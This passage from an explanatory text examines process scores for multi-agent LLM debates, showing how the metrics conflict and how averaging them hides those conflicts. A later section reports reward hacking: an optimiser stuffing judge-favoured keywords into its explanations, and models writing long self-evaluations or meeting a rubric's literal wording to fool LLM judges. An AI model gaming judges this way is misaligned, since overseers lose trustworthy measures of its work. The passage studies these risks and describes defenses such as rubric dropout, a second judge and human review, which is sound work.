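A change that improves one process score can make another worse, even with perfect judges. In the table below, the agents either add all eight opening claims to their joint position or stop as soon as they agree in round three. If they stop, the closest thing they have to a final text is A's proposal, which includes none of those claims.

| Version of the debate | Crux engagement (factual crux) | Repetition rate | Raw retention | Balance |
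|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Joint position lists all eight claims | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Debate stops in round three | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.24 |

Listing the claims adds back the five that the joint position leaves out. But each of these restates an earlier claim, so repetition rises from 12/24 to 17/29. Scoring the joint position separately, as with summaries, avoids this conflict.

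The conflict created by early agreement is harder to remove. Stopping in round three cuts the five restatements in the joint position, which improves the repetition score. It also raises crux engagement from 3/9 to 3/6, because three turns that ignored the buses no longer count. Two of the four scores improve, even though the agents do no more to help early-shift workers and give the council less information.

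Concentrating on a crux can also reduce retention. Suppose the agents spend all nine later turns on whether the buses will run first, and their joint position mentions only the fall in traffic and the missing early bus. Crux engagement rises to 1, while raw retention falls from 3/8 to 2/8. This is probably a better debate, because critical retention doubles from 1/4 to 2/4. Crux engagement conflicts mostly with raw retention, which weights C's point about the cameras as heavily as B's main objection. But if the question had ten critical claims and one dominant crux, critical retention would fall too.

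Averaging the scores hides these conflicts. If a grader subtracts the repetition rate from 1, so that higher is better, and averages all four columns, the original debate scores 0.36, the padded version 0.50 and the shortened one 0.34. The padded version scores highest only because it copies out eight sentences. Different weights could reverse the order, and the formulas don't determine how much retention is worth a given amount of repetition.

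Experiments have found a similar conflict between interaction and convergence. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* had three small models forecast how 20 economic events would affect US inflation. It ran each event with five random seeds under four sets of rules for what each model could see. The interaction score was the share of turns that named another agent and used a word such as "agree" or "challenge". The convergence score was the fraction by which the variance of the forecasts fell from the first round to the second, or zero if the variance rose.

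| Rules | Interaction | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see earlier turns in the same round | 0.320 | 0.434 |
| Agents see the previous round | 0.282 | 0.359 |
| Agents see the previous round, and a judge reorders them and silences the weakest | 0.256 | 0.647 |
| Agents see nothing from one another | not applicable | 0.325 |

The rules with the most interaction produced significantly less convergence than the rules under which a judge silenced an agent. A designer may therefore have to choose between interaction and convergence, but this doesn't prove that interaction itself prevents agreement, because the rules differed in several ways. The interaction score is also crude, since "I agree with Agent B" would count even if the agent gave no reason.

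In the bottom row, agents that never saw one another's forecasts still had a convergence score of 0.325, and neither of the ordinary debate formats scored significantly higher. This is partly because the formula counts every increase in variance as zero. If forecasts vary at random, some groups will move closer together and others further apart, but only those that move closer raise the average. As with Shu's judges, a grader needs a baseline without interaction to tell how much convergence the debate produced.

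Silencing an agent could also raise the score without changing anyone's mind. If a grader scored the congestion-charge debate without B after round one, the variance of the stances would fall from 2.67 to 1 even if A and C stayed at +2 and 0. The convergence score would be 0.63, although the only change was the removal of the main opponent. The same could have happened in the experiment if the final variance left out the silenced agent's forecast.

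### Selecting or training on a score

Developers can use process scores to describe existing debates, to choose between prompts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score well. The last two uses risk *reward hacking*, in which a system raises an imperfect score while the quality that the score stands for stays the same or falls.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple model of the problem. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and the score that an LLM judge gives under it is

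$$J = r + B + \epsilon$$

where $r$ is the true quality of the output, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. A developer who raises $J$ doesn't know which of the three has gone up.

Choosing among existing debates is less dangerous than training. Suppose quality, bias and noise are independent and follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. If a debate scores $j$ points above average, its expected quality above average is

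$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}\,j$$

If the variances are 1, 2 and 1, a debate that scores 4 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Choosing it still helps, but much less than the score suggests. But bias and quality may not be independent. If padding a debate raises the judge's score and makes the debate worse, choosing the highest-scoring debate can do harm. Training increases this risk because the system can learn to produce padding that was rare or absent in the original debates.

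There is good evidence that this happens with LLM judges outside debate. In one of Wahi's cases, an automatic optimiser revised a prompt to improve the score for its explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser began wrapping every explanation in standard text filled with them. The score rose although the added text meant nothing. The optimiser broke no rules and needed no answer key, so a process score without a key is just as vulnerable to this.

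Researchers have found similar behaviour in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites findings that models learn to meet the literal wording of a rubric while their answers get worse overall. It also cites an earlier finding that, beyond a certain point, training against a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) lowered the score given by a better reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cautions against combining these studies into a single law, because their tasks, judges and measures differ.

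None of these studies trained debaters on crux engagement, repetition, retention or balance, so the concern that doing so would cause trouble rests on how the measures work. A system rewarded for balance could learn to spread its concessions over several rounds. If B moved to 0 in round three and to +1 only in round four, the balance of the congestion-charge debate would rise from 0.24 to 0.52, even though B would accept the same compromise and A would still not have explained how early-shift workers would travel.

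Rewarding several measures together would block some shortcuts. A system that copied every claim into every turn would score well on retention but badly on repetition. It might still satisfy both measures by listing every claim once at the end without discussing any of them. Keeping one measure out of the reward and using it only for checks would be safer, because the system would have no direct incentive to exploit it.

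*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion. To detect the problem, it also has a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

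A developer could use the same check for debates by plotting both judges' scores for crux engagement during training. But the stronger judge can also be wrong, and contested questions have no answer key to reveal an error that both judges share. If both give credit for "We recognise the need for early buses", the gap between their scores won't grow, however often the agents write it. People who know what counts as an answer, including some who work the early shift, would need to read a random sample of the transcripts.
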